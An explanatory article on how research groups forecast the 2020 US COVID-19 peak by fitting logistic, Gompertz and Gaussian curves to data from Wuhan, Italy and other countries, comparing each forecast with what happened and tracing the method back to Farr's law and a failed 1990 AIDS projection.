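# Forecasting the 2020 US COVID-19 peak by fitting curves to other countries' epidemics

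## The US epidemic of 2020 and the idea of forecasting it with a curve

Curve-fitting is a way of forecasting an epidemic without modelling how the disease spreads. The forecaster chooses a mathematical curve, adjusts it to fit the counts of cases or deaths so far, and uses the rest of the curve to predict the coming weeks. In early 2020, several research groups used this method to predict when the US COVID-19 epidemic would peak and how high. At the time, US counts covered only the rise, so the groups based the peak and decline on reference countries, meaning countries or regions that the virus had hit earlier. At first they relied mainly on the Chinese city of Wuhan.

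The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released the first version of the best-known forecast in late March 2020. White House officials cited the forecast, which predicted deaths and the demand for hospital beds, intensive-care beds and ventilators, with the peak in the second week of April.

### The course of the epidemic

Reported cases are infections that health authorities have confirmed and counted, so their number depends on how many people get tested. Daily counts are the new cases or deaths reported each day, and they fluctuate. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, recorded 25,765 new cases on 5 April 2020, 42,613 on 6 April and 22,025 on 7 April. Paperwork caused most of that swing. Analysts therefore smooth the series by averaging each day with the six before it, and the peak of a wave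 is the day when this seven-day average is highest.

In the CDC's *Trends in Number of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths in the US*, average daily cases rose from under 2,000 on 19 March to 31,923 on 12 April. The average then fell so slowly that it was close to a plateau. It was back above 30,000 on 26 April, was still 27,024 on 4 May, and did not reach its low of 20,035 until 30 May. The rise from about 20,700 to the peak took 11 days, and the fall back below that level took 47. Cases rose again in June, and the average reached 67,260 on 24 July, more than twice the April peak. A much larger wave followed a lull in September, with the average reaching 221,347 on 17 December, the highest of the calendar year, and 249,047 on 11 January 2021. The White House's *COVID-19 Press Briefing* (2021) puts the same three peaks within a day of these dates and within 300 cases of these figures.

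The peak in deaths is harder to date. By day of report, the CDC's seven-day average peaked at 2,856 on 21 April, but that average includes 15 April, when 6,489 deaths were reported. The day before, New York City had begun to count people who had probably died of COVID-19 but had never been tested. Matthews, Sisak and Villeneuve (2020), in *Death toll soars after New York City counts 'probable' fatalities*, reported 3,778 of these deaths, which probably account for much of the jump. The highest average that excludes 15 April is 2,252, on 23 April.

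The CDC's National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) avoids the problem by sorting death certificates by date of death. In its *Daily Updates of Totals by Week and State* (2021), deaths peaked at 17,099 in the week ending 18 April, or roughly 2,440 a day. Weekly deaths then fell for ten weeks, to 3,808, before rising to a lower summer peak.

| Wave | Cases, seven-day average | Deaths by day of report, seven-day average | Deaths by date of death, per week |
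|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2020 | 31,923 (12 April) | 2,856 (21 April); 2,252 (23 April) without the New York batch day | 17,099 (week ending 18 April) |
| Summer 2020 | 67,260 (24 July) | 1,145 (1 August) | 8,257 (week ending 1 August) |
| Winter 2020–21 | 249,047 (11 January) | 3,357 (13 January, in counts to 20 January) | Over 16,000 in early December; later weeks incomplete in mid-January |

"The 2020 US peak" can therefore mean several things. For cases, it may be the April peak, the July peak or the December high, though the winter wave did not peak until 2021. By day of report, average deaths were highest in April, at 2,856, but excluding the batch day brings that average below the 2,682 of 23 December. IHME's first forecasts covered deaths and hospital use in the first wave, which rose and fell between March and about early June. Its announcement, carried by the University of Washington,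 referred to the "current wave" and defined the end of that wave as fewer than ten deaths a day nationwide. The July and winter peaks in cases therefore don't show whether IHME correctly forecast the first wave's peak.

The heights of the case peaks are not directly comparable either, because testing changed. In *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022) estimated infections from reported cases and deaths. They estimated that testing detected about 13% of infections in the median state from March to May 2020, and that the national figure varied between 24% and 35% from September. The December high in reported cases was about seven times the April peak. Based on those estimates, the ratio for actual infections would be about three or four, though the estimates for single states are very uncertain.

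The epidemic also peaked at different times in different parts of the country, and the national peak of April 2020 was largely that of the Northeast. Oster, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Trends in Number and Distribution of COVID-19 Hotspot Counties*, tracked counties where cases were rising fast. In March and April, 40% of northeastern counties, home to 84% of the region's people, met their criteria on at least one day, compared with 8% to 13% of counties in other regions. In June and July the shares were 28% in the South and 22% in the West, while the Northeast's had dropped to 9%. A National Science Foundation summary of a study in *Nature* (NSF, 2021) describes spring and winter waves in New York and Chicago, summer and winter waves in Los Angeles and Phoenix, and all three in Miami. Chitwood and colleagues estimate that daily infections per head were highest in November or December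 in 45 states.

### What was known in late March 2020

The forecasters could see none of this when they began. On 26 March the CDC average was 149 deaths a day, up nearly sevenfold from 22 a week earlier. Growth that fast gave them little basis for predicting where it would stop.

Hospitals could not wait for the US epidemic to peak before planning for it. According to the University of Washington, IHME built its forecast because the university's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments had asked when COVID-19 would overwhelm their capacity to treat patients. They needed a date and a number of beds so that hospitals could decide when to cancel planned surgery, how many wards to convert, and how many nurses to retrain for intensive care. An estimate of how many Americans would eventually catch the virus would be much less useful for these decisions.

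Wuhan offered the only complete example of an epidemic's rise and fall. It had imposed strict distancing on 23 January, its daily deaths had peaked 27 days later, and by 15 March it was recording at most one new infection a day. The other Chinese provinces had contained the virus before it caused a general outbreak, so they offered no comparable curve.

Italy's epidemic was further along than that of the United States but had not clearly turned. On 27 March Silvio Brusaferro, the head of Italy's national health institute, told reporters "We have not peaked yet", though he saw signs of a slowdown and thought the peak might be days away (Medical Xpress, *Italy virus could peak soon but more sacrifices to come*, 2020). Four days later, the Italian news agency ANSA (2020) reported that Brusaferro thought the country had reached a plateau and had warned that the descent had not yet started. IHME's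 researchers named Italy and Spain as countries with more advanced epidemics whose later course would reduce the uncertainty about the American one. In late March, the evidence about how the epidemic declines after its peak therefore came from one Chinese city under an unusually strict lockdown.

### Compartmental models and IHME's objection to them

Forecasters usually approached such a question with a compartmental model, which divides a population into groups by stage of infection and moves people between them according to rules. In the common SEIR version, the groups are susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or removed.

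A simpler version without the exposed group shows the mechanism. Let N be the population, S the number still susceptible and I the number infectious. Each day:

- new infections = β × I × S/N
- recoveries and deaths = γ × I

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover or die each day. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the number of people one case infects at the start of the epidemic. The number of infectious people grows while new infections exceed recoveries and deaths, which happens when S/N, the susceptible share of the population, is larger than 1/R₀. If R₀ is 2.5, growth stops when 60% of the population has caught the virus and 40% is still susceptible.

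An epidemic can peak this way, when too few people are left to infect. It can also peak because β falls, as people meet less often or governments close schools and shops. The two kinds of peak can be very different in size.

IHME's researchers decided against a compartmental model mainly because, they argued, the published ones generally assumed that people mix at random and implied that 25% to 70% of the population would eventually become infected. At the fatality rates then reported, that meant millions of American deaths. But in Wuhan, new infections had almost stopped when confirmed cases amounted to less than 0.5% of the population. Infections fell because residents had stopped meeting one another, not because the city had run short of susceptible people. A model that left out this change in behavior would overstate the need for hospital beds.

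The 25% to 70% range refers to all infections and the 0.5% only to confirmed ones, so the two are only loosely comparable. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimated about 6.45 million US infections by 18 April 2020, against 721,245 confirmed cases, or about nine infections per confirmed case, with a plausible range of 3 to 20. If Wuhan had also had nine infections per confirmed case, its true share would still have been under 5%, and even with twenty it would have been under 10%, so the objection still holds.

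However, this rules out only a compartmental model with a fixed β. A modeller can lower β from the day the schools close, and the simulated epidemic then turns early, as Wuhan's did. In March 2020, it was hard to know how much to lower it. American closures were only days old, and COVID-19 deaths occur weeks after infection, so US death counts did not yet reflect the effect of the closures. IHME therefore skipped modelling transmission and took the effect of distancing from the shape of Wuhan's death curve.

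### From a bell to an S

Forecasters can fit a curve to daily counts or to cumulative counts, the running total up to a given day. Both contain the same information. Suppose an outbreak kills 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 people on five successive days. The daily counts form a bell shape, while the running totals of 1, 5, 11, 15 and 16 form a stretched S that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The steepest step of the S, from 5 to 11, falls on the day when daily deaths peak. Forecasting that peak therefore means forecasting when the cumulative curve will stop steepening.

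IHME fitted an S-shaped curve to cumulative deaths, with three adjustable numbers for each place: the final level, the date of the steepest rise, and how fast the rise happens. This curve implies that daily deaths follow a symmetric bell curve, which is a strong assumption. Deaths must fall at the same pace as they rose, so half of all deaths have occurred by the peak. The first wave in the United States did not follow this pattern. Weekly NCHS figures add up to about 47,000 deaths by the end of the peak week in April and about 115,000 by 6 June. Even with the whole peak week included, only 41% of the deaths to early June had occurred.

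The method is attractive because it needs only three numbers per place, which can be estimated from a short record of deaths without knowing how many people are infected or how often they meet. The drawback is that nothing in the formula corresponds to a cause. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days and deaths*, a review of IHME's paper from May 2020, called the approach purely statistical, "with no epidemiological basis", and pointed out that a shape fixed in advance cannot represent a slow decline or a resurgence. A single bell curve has only one peak, however people behave, whereas a compartmental model can produce a second wave if the modeller raises β again.

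Christopher Murray, the director of IHME, said in the University of Washington's announcement that the estimates assumed "continued and uninterrupted vigilance" from the public, health workers and government, and that the epidemic's course would worsen dramatically if people relaxed. The result was therefore a conditional projection of what would happen if people stayed vigilant. A forecast, in the strict sense, is a prediction of what will happen, so it has to include a guess about whether people will relax. Readers who wanted a date for the peak could easily mistake the projection for a forecast.

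Forecasters express uncertainty with a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the later observation with a stated probability, usually 95%. IHME called its ranges uncertainty intervals, and the one for total deaths over four months ran from about 38,000 to 162,000. A single observation provides little evidence of whether the stated probability was accurate. With many forecasts, one can compute the coverage, the share of observations that fell inside their intervals. For 95% intervals, it should be about 95%.

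Forecast intervals normally widen further into the future, since more can go wrong in three months than in three days. The reviewers at Johns Hopkins noticed that IHME's intervals for daily deaths instead narrowed toward the summer. The bell shape is enough to cause this. Whatever their height or timing, all the curves the method could produce fell close to zero by June, so the range between them narrowed. The range for cumulative deaths stayed wide because each curve levels off at a different total.

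## Choosing what to count and which countries to learn from

Before using Italy's epidemic to predict the American one, a forecaster has to make the two records comparable by choosing between cases and deaths, matching days in Italy to days in the United States, and adjusting for a US population more than five times as large. These choices can move the forecast peak by several days and change its height by a factor of three or more.

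### Cases or deaths

Cases give an earlier signal than deaths. Nordt and Herdener (2020), in *A pragmatic model to forecast the COVID-19 epidemic in different countries*, fitted bell curves to confirmed cases and deaths in 20 countries. They estimated that deaths trailed cases by about three days in Italy and Spain, six in the United States and China, and nine or ten in Germany and France. Cases are also far more numerous than deaths, so random variation matters less. But case counts are delayed too. Stokes, Zambrano and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 Case Surveillance*, found that about a quarter of US cases reached the CDC 15 days or more after symptoms began.

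The main problem with counting cases is that countries differ in how much they test. Nordt and Herdener estimated deaths at 2% of confirmed cases in South Korea, 3% in Germany, 6% in the United States, 13% in Italy, 22% in the United Kingdom and 25% in France. Older populations and overcrowded hospitals may explain part of this variation, but they can hardly explain a twelvefold difference between France and South Korea. France and the United Kingdom were probably confirming a much smaller share of their infections than South Korea was. The German broadcaster DW made the same point about the UK over the Easter weekend, when deaths there were 12.5% of confirmed cases.

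Undercounting has little effect on a forecast of the peak date if the share of infections confirmed stays constant. If a country always confirms one infection in ten, its reported cases peak on the same day as its infections, at a tenth of the height. A changing share also distorts the date. Suppose infections fall from 10,000 one week to 9,000 the next, while the share confirmed rises from 10% to 13%. Reported cases then rise from 1,000 to 1,170, and the epidemic still seems to be growing. The United States was expanding its testing in late March, so its reported cases could be misleading in this way.

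Death counts depend less on testing than case counts do, because hospitals tested severely ill patients first. But they were incomplete too. In April, New York City added probable deaths, which made up more than a third of its new total of just over 10,000, according to CBS News' *Coronavirus updates from April 14, 2020* (2020).

### Aligning the clocks and scaling for population

The virus spread in Italy before it spread widely in the United States, so the two epidemics were at different stages on the same calendar date. Forecasters therefore count days from when each country crosses a threshold, such as its 100th confirmed case. Nordt and Herdener discarded all earlier data, reasoning that 100 cases probably indicate local transmission.

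The threshold can be a number of cases or a rate per head, and the choice affects the forecast. The United States has about 330 million people and Italy about 60 million, so the United States needs about 550 cases to match Italy's rate at 100 cases. US deaths were doubling roughly every two and a half days in late March. If cases doubled at that pace, the United States would go from 100 to 550 in about six days. A forecaster who copied Italy's timing would therefore put the US peak about six days later with the per-head threshold than with the 100-case threshold. IHME counted days from a threshold in deaths per head, which also makes the starting day less dependent on testing than a threshold in cases would.

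Population affects the height of the peak as well. Copying Italy's case numbers would give the United States a peak as high as Italy's, while copying its cases per head would give one five and a half times as high. Neither method is obviously right. In the first weeks, 100 cases can grow just as fast in a small country as in a large one, because both have plenty of people left to infect, but later the virus has more cities to reach in a large country.

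### Liu and Guo's forecasts with one reference country at a time

The statisticians Ziyue Liu and Wensheng Guo estimated the effect of population from the data. Their preprint, posted on 30 March 2020, used Johns Hopkins case counts up to 26 March from China, South Korea, Italy, France, Iran, Germany, Spain and the United States. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Government Responses Matter*, set day 1 for each country as the first day with at least 100 cases. They then modelled the logarithm of cumulative cases as a sum:

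log(cases) = 0.34 × log(population) + shared curve + the country's own deviation + noise

The shared curve is the average trajectory of the eight countries. The deviation is a second smooth curve that differs for each country, so Italy can be above the average and South Korea below it. Neither curve has a fixed shape such as a bell or an S.

The coefficient would be 1 if cases were proportional to population and 0 if population made no difference. It is 0.34, which means that doubling the population raises expected cases by only 27%. The United States, with 5.5 times Italy's population, would have about 1.8 times as many cases at the same stage. But the estimate is based on only eight countries. China, by far the largest of them, had contained its epidemic at about 82,000 cases with a lockdown, and that probably pulled the coefficient down.

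To forecast US cases, Liu and Guo chose one of the other countries as the reference and used its record as the prior, meaning the starting expectation that US data then correct. The calculation had three steps:

- They used the reference country's whole record to refine the estimate of the shared curve.
- They ran the US counts through a Kalman filter, an algorithm that compares each day's count with the prediction for that day and corrects the estimate accordingly. This produced the US deviation from the shared curve.
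- They continued both curves past 26 March, up to the last day that the reference country had reached on its own clock.

They did this separately with Italy, South Korea and China. Using Italy, they forecast that US cases would pass 300,000 around 4 April. Johns Hopkins' count that day was 300,915, according to New Straits Times' *US Covid-19 cases surge past 300,000* (2020). Using South Korea, they forecast that cases would pass 200,000 around 6 April, but the count had reached 203,608 by 1 April, according to Medical Xpress' *US surpasses 200,000 coronavirus cases* (2020). Using China, they forecast that cases would pass 150,000 around 11 April, but the count passed 500,000 that day, according to *US COVID-19 cases top 500,000; India extends lockdown* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease center.

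| Reference country | Forecast of cumulative US cases | Johns Hopkins count |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Over 300,000 around 4 April | 300,915 on 4 April |
| South Korea | Over 200,000 around 6 April | 203,608 on 1 April |
| China | Over 150,000 around 11 April | Over 500,000 on 11 April |

Liu and Guo expected the failures with South Korea and China. In their preprint, they rejected both countries as references because US cases by 26 March were already well above the upper limits of the 95% prediction intervals based on them. This check is useful because it needs no future data. With Italy as the reference, most of the US counts fell inside the intervals, though "most" is a looser standard than the 95% expected of such intervals.

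Liu and Guo noted that their intervals were much narrower than those of most existing methods because of the information from the reference country. But they calculated each interval on the assumption that the chosen country was a good guide, so the uncertainty about which country to choose appeared only in the large differences between the three forecasts.

The forecast based on Italy was conditional. Liu and Guo wrote that cases would exceed 300,000 "unless strong measures are adopted", and elsewhere that the forecast assumed US policies would have effects similar to Italy's. By 1 April, according to Medical Xpress, more than eight in ten Americans were under stay-at-home orders. Cases still passed 300,000 when forecast. Most of the people who tested positive by 4 April had probably caught the virus before the orders could have much effect, so the result gives little evidence about whether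 American measures worked as well as Italy's.

Liu and Guo had no reference country whose epidemic both resembled that of the United States and had already passed its peak. Their forecast could extend only as far as Italy's own record, which gave no evidence about the US peak because Italy had not clearly peaked in late March. South Korea and China were past their first peaks, but their trajectories did not match the US data.

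A cumulative count is also a poor guide to future daily cases. The total of 300,000 cases on 4 April was compatible with daily cases soon falling, staying level for a month or continuing to rise.

### Combining 251 countries and regions

A forecaster can learn from every available country at once instead of choosing one reference. Levente Kriston did this in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (2020), using cumulative cases from 251 countries and regions up to 29 March. The model gave each region its own S-shaped curve with five parameters, one of which allowed the decline to be slower or faster than the rise. It assumed that the parameters varied around a common average, which pulled unusual regions toward the typical course. The model used no information about closures.

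Kriston published the forecasts in early April and later scored them against the counts of 12 April, 29 April and 29 May. The median error was under 20% each time, and Kriston described the accuracy for most regions as surprising. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in that median. The share of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of three was about 20% after two weeks, 39% after a month and 48% after two months.

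For the United States, the forecast was 1.4 times the reported count after two weeks, 2.0 times after a month and 1.5 times after two months. The improvement in May is misleading, because it happened only when the real epidemic continued for longer than the fitted curve implied. The ratios imply that the forecast grew by roughly half a million cases, from about 2.1 million in late April to 2.6 million in late May, while the reported total grew by about 700,000.

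The largest errors came from regions far from the average. After two months, the model had overestimated Austria's cases fourfold and underestimated Belarus's by a factor of more than 100. Kriston concluded that data from comparable regions would probably improve a forecast for a particular region, but in March 2020 it was hard to know which regions were comparable.

### Forecasts of the case peak

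Two groups went further and dated the US peak in cases. Barmparis and Tsironis (2020), in *Estimating the infection horizon of COVID-19 in eight countries*, used counts up to 4 April from Greece, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Spain, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two physicists, at the University of Crete, took one thing from China, which was the shape of the curve. Apart from 13 February, when reporting problems produced a single day with 15,141 cases, China's daily cases followed a Gaussian, the symmetric bell of the normal distribution:

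daily cases on day x = a × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here a is the height of the peak, μ its date and σ the width of the bell. Barmparis and Tsironis fitted all three separately for each country, which avoids the problems of alignment and scaling. They counted days from each country's first case, but starting on a different day would only have shifted μ by the difference, and a can be fitted to a population of any size. However, fitting each country separately also meant that they did not use China's experience to estimate when another country would peak.

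Nordt and Herdener, of the Psychiatric Hospital of the University of Zurich, also used bell curves but drew more on other countries' epidemics. They argued that the waves should last about equally long because governments had reacted similarly, at first ignoring the epidemic and then introducing similar measures. Their model therefore gave nearly every country the same σ, about nine days, but let the date and size of the peak vary. With that width, 99% of a wave's cases occur within 45 to 48 days.

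The two forecasts for the United States were similar. The height of a bell equals its total divided by about 2.5σ, which makes it possible to work out the peak that each forecast implied:

| | Barmparis and Tsironis | Nordt and Herdener | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of data | 4 April | 6 April | |
| Peak in cases | 5 April | 8 April | 12 April |
| Cases per day at the peak | About 30,000 | About 32,000 | About 32,000 |
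| Total cases in the wave | 654,207 | 727,944 | 1,761,503 by 30 May |

Both forecasts predicted the peak's height well, and their dates were closer than the table shows. The seven-day average for 12 April covers 6 to 12 April, so its midpoint is 9 April. Relative to that date, Nordt and Herdener were one day early and Barmparis and Tsironis were four days early. The average for 12 April is also the last to include the inflated count of 6 April, so a difference of a few days means little. But neither forecast gave hospitals much warning. Each used data from within two days of its predicted peak and appeared after the predicted date, on 10 and 11 April.

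The forecast totals were far too low. Nordt and Herdener's 95% interval for US cases was 653,683 to 802,205, but the CDC's *Cases of Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19) in the U.S* (2020) listed 865,585 by 23 April. Their interval for deaths was 36,591 to 53,286, but deaths had passed 57,000 by 28 April, according to MPR News' *U.S. surpasses 1 million coronavirus cases* (2020). Stokes and colleagues counted 103,700 deaths and 1.76 million cases by 30 May, both more than twice the central forecasts. The few thousand probable deaths added in April explain little of the gap.

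The error came from predicting too fast a decline. A bell curve with Nordt and Herdener's height and width falls below 20,700 cases a day within nine days of its peak, but the US average took 47 days. Barmparis and Tsironis considered the wave practically over four σ after the peak, when their curve gives about ten cases a day. They expected that to happen by 10 May, but the reported average was still above 20,000 then.

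A single bell of the common width did not fit seven of the 20 countries in Nordt and Herdener's data. South Korea's first wave lasted only about 28 days and Austria's about 36, so the researchers gave both countries their own widths. They also added a second bell for China, South Korea, Japan, Iran, Denmark and Sweden. A forecaster can make such exceptions only after the data show they are needed, and on 6 April the US data showed a rise with no decline. About half of the 20 countries had not yet peaked either, so there were few complete declines from which to estimate the common width.

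Barmparis and Tsironis fitted a bell curve that matched the US total on 4 April to within about 1%, yet the eventual total was at least 2.7 times their forecast. Refitting the curves each day gave a better warning that a forecast was unreliable. Over five daily runs from 31 March, the predicted peak dates for the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Greece varied by about two weeks. The dates for Italy, Spain and the Netherlands were much steadier, because these countries already seemed to be past their peaks.

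## Choosing a curve and fitting it before the peak

Any curve fitted before the peak can give peak dates as unstable as Barmparis and Tsironis's, because curves with very different peaks can match the early counts almost equally well. The forecast then depends on the type of curve the forecaster chose and on small errors in the data.

### Logistic, Gompertz and log-quadratic curves

Most forecasters who fitted curves in 2020 used one of three kinds. The logistic and Gompertz curves describe the cumulative count C on day t. K is the final total, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the day when daily counts peak:

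- logistic: C = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- Gompertz: C = K × e^(−e^(−r(t − t₀)))

On a logistic curve, cumulative cases grow exponentially at first, then more slowly as they approach the final total, K. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate falls from the first day, quickly at first and then more gradually, so new cases decline slowly after the peak.

The log-quadratic curve describes the daily count y instead:

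- log-quadratic: ln y = a + bt − ct²

Here b is the growth rate on day 0 and c determines how fast that rate falls. The daily count peaks on day b/(2c) at e^(a + b²/(4c)). The logarithm of the daily count follows a parabola, so the count itself follows a Gaussian curve. Barmparis and Tsironis used this shape, as did Nordt and Herdener. The running total of a Gaussian curve is the error-function curve that IHME fitted to deaths.

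| Curve | Share of the final total reached by the peak | Time to fall from the peak to a tenth of it, compared with the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 50% | Equal |
| Gompertz | 37% | About twice as long |
| Log-quadratic | 50% | Equal |

None of the three curves matches the first US wave. Average daily cases took more than four times as long to fall from the peak to below 20,700 as they had taken to rise from that level to the peak. On a Gompertz curve, the same fall would take only about 1.4 times as long as the rise.

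A forecaster can add a parameter that makes the decline faster or slower, as in the generalized logistic curve, but counts from before the peak contain little information about the decline. Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, tried the generalized logistic curve on early case counts from 28 countries and did not get a complete fit for any of them. A symmetric curve avoids this problem because its decline mirrors its rise.

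### Why early counts do not fix the peak

Suppose that daily cases follow a log-quadratic curve with a growth rate of 0.25 on day 0:

ln(daily count) = 0.25t − ct²

If c is 0.005, daily cases peak on day 25 at about 23 times their starting level. If c is 0.004, they peak on day 31 at about 50 times their starting level, and the final total is about 2.4 times as large as when c is 0.005. The table shows the daily counts as multiples of the count on day 0.

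| Day | c = 0.005 | c = 0.004 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 8.2 | 10.5% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 25% |
| 20 | 20.1 | 30.0 | 49% |
| 25 | 22.8 | 42.5 | 87% |

On day 10, a forecaster would have to detect a difference of about 10% to tell which peak was coming. Real counts are much noisier than that, as the CDC's daily figures for early April show.

The forecaster's task is even harder because the initial growth rate is also unknown. With a growth rate of 0.24 and c at 0.004, the daily count stays within 2.5% of the first column through day 10, when the two are equal. The slightly lower growth rate offsets the weaker slowdown until after the forecast is due. But this epidemic peaks on day 30 at 37 times its starting level, while the one in the first column peaks on day 25 at 23 times.

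### Slowing growth without a peak

In these examples a peak is certain to come, and only its date and height are in doubt. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argued that slowing growth does not even guarantee a peak. The researchers, based in Madrid, added a lockdown to a simple compartmental model. Each day, susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q, and confined people leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they stop complying. People in confinement cannot catch the virus. The reproduction number gradually falls from R₀ to

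R₀ × p/(p + q)

If this value is below 1, infections peak and decline. If it is above 1, they keep growing exponentially, but more slowly, until too few susceptible people remain to sustain that growth. Growth slows in both cases while people are entering confinement, so the slowdown alone does not show whether the lockdown will succeed.

The model also gives a formula for the date of the peak. With β as the infection rate and γ as the combined rate of recovery and death, infections peak after this many days of lockdown:

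t = 1/(p + q) × ln[βq / (γ(p + q) − βp)]

When the lockdown is barely strong enough to make infections peak, γ(p + q) − βp is close to zero, and a tiny change in p, the share of confined people who leave each day, moves the peak by weeks. Castro and colleagues' central estimates for Spain were 0.425 for β, 0.021 for γ and 0.062 for q. With these values, infections peak after 54 days if p is 0.1% and after 87 days if it is 0.3%. If p is 0.35%, the lockdown never makes infections peak.

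Using Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, Castro and colleagues estimated a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak. Active cases peaked around 18 April. This is compatible with the estimate, because events with a 26% chance often happen. The estimate also assumed the lockdown would stay as it was, but Spain tightened it from 30 March by closing all non-essential businesses for two weeks.

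Forecasts made before the peak would have been uncertain even with perfect data. Castro and colleagues generated error-free counts from their own model, using parameter values for which the lockdown fails. When they fitted the model to the growth phase of these counts, it still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would succeed and a wide range of possible trajectories. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range. Even three weeks after the Spanish peak, the date when active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months.

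The 26% figure is not very reliable, because the central estimates imply an R₀ of about 20, whereas Blanco and colleagues put the range of published estimates at 1.5 to 6.5. Castro and colleagues cautioned that values fitted to such a simple model need not match direct measurements. But the argument about slowing growth does not depend on the exact values, only on whether a lockdown can slow an epidemic without stopping it.

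Logistic and Gompertz curves leave out this possibility. Both level off at K, so every fit includes a peak, whatever the data. Castro and colleagues pointed out that such curves also cannot reproduce the long plateaus that followed the peaks in Spain and Italy. A log-quadratic fit produces a peak unless c is zero or negative, which means that growth is steady or accelerating. It cannot represent growth that slows and then continues at a lower rate.

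### Farr's law and the AIDS projection of 1990

*A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* traces the idea that epidemics follow a bell curve to William Farr's 1840 report to the Registrar General of England and Wales. Farr's law holds that epidemics rise and fall in a roughly symmetric pattern, and *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* links IHME's choice of a symmetric curve to this law.

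In March 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California used Farr's law to forecast the US AIDS epidemic from annual cases between 1982 and 1987. The forecaster divides each year's cases by the previous year's and assumes that this growth ratio shrinks by a constant factor every year. *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan* (Nishiura, 2007) gives the factor for AIDS as 0.8647. The growth ratio of a log-quadratic curve also shrinks by a constant factor, e^(−2c), so Farr's method produces the same bell-shaped curve.

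The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990) gives the resulting figures. Cases numbered 19,333 in 1987 and were projected to number 21,978 in 1988, a growth ratio of 1.137. Multiplying that ratio by 0.8647 gives 0.983, and so 21,604 cases in 1989. Multiplying by 0.8647 again gives a ratio of 0.850, and so 18,363 cases in 1990. Continuing this way gives 921 cases in 1995, by which time Bregman and Langmuir expected a total of about 200,000.

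Cases kept rising instead. The table below shows diagnoses among adults and adolescents from *AIDS cases and deaths, by year and age group*. The 1993 projection uses the same ratios.

| Year | Bregman and Langmuir | Later count of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 19,333 (data) | 28,564 |
| 1988 | 21,978 | 35,447 |
| 1989 | 21,604 | 42,674 |
| 1990 | 18,363 | 48,634 |
| 1993 | About 4,700 | 78,834 |

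By the end of 1990, adult and adolescent AIDS diagnoses had reached about 197,000. CDC's *HIV and AIDS* counted 774,467 reported cases by the end of 2000, nearly four times the projected total. The CDC linked the peak of the early 1990s to a wider definition of AIDS adopted in 1993, so the height of that peak depends partly on the definition. But diagnoses more than doubled between 1988 and 1992, whereas the projection was for them to fall by more than half.

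The data probably exaggerated the slowdown. The later count is higher than Bregman and Langmuir's by 27% for 1982 and by 48% for 1987. Late reports and changes in definition would both make the gap larger in later years. If the counts for the most recent years are the least complete, an epidemic appears to be slowing when it is not, and the fitted peak comes too early.

Other evidence contradicted the projection at the time. According to Nishiura, a survey from the late 1980s had estimated the number of Americans living with HIV at five times the projected total of AIDS cases. AIDS usually develops years after infection, so many of those people would later develop AIDS but did not yet appear in the annual counts. Nishiura considers the projection's main flaw to be that it ignored the infection process. The journal published the projection alongside two critical editorials by researchers from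 the CDC and the National Cancer Institute. Its editor, George Lundberg, told reporters that three reviewers had urged publication and that the historical approach might still prove right.

Farr's law came back into use in 2020, when *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* forecast that new cases and deaths would fall substantially by 10 June, worldwide and in 56 countries. Instead, the worldwide case count rose from about ten million around the middle of the year (Blanco and colleagues) to about 21.3 million by 16 August (*Using time-dependent reproduction number to predict turning points of COVID-19 outbreak*).

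### Linton's daily forecasts

In *When will the Covid-19 pandemic peak?* (2020), Oliver Linton, an economist at the University of Cambridge, fitted the log-quadratic curve to each country's most recent 21 days of cases and deaths, without using data from other countries. On 2 April 2020, Linton estimated that US cases would peak within a day, with a 95% interval of plus or minus two and a half days. The fitted values imply a peak of about 24,800 cases a day. The actual peak was about 32,000 a day and came several days after the interval ended. The paper's text gives a different estimate of around five days, plus or minus six, and that range includes the date of the actual peak.

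For countries earlier in their epidemics, the data barely constrained the date of the peak. Linton put the peak in British cases 15 days away, plus or minus 31, and the French peak 22 days away, plus or minus 55. The estimate for the Philippines was 277 days, plus or minus 30,789 days (about 84 years). Linton could not give a date for the peak in US deaths because the fitted curve bent upward.

The British forecast also changed quickly, as four more days of data cut the predicted total almost in half. On 2 April, Linton expected a peak of 8,000 cases a day around 17 April and just over 255,000 cases in total. In a post for the London School of Economics that used data up to 6 April, Linton expected a peak of about 5,500 a day before 11 April and about 132,000 cases in total.

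The same post stated that the United States had "credibly passed its peak" and that new cases worldwide would become negligible within 40 days, bringing the final total to nearly 2.3 million. The US peak came less than a week after the post, but average daily cases there never fell below 20,000 that spring. By the middle of the year, the worldwide total was more than four times the forecast.

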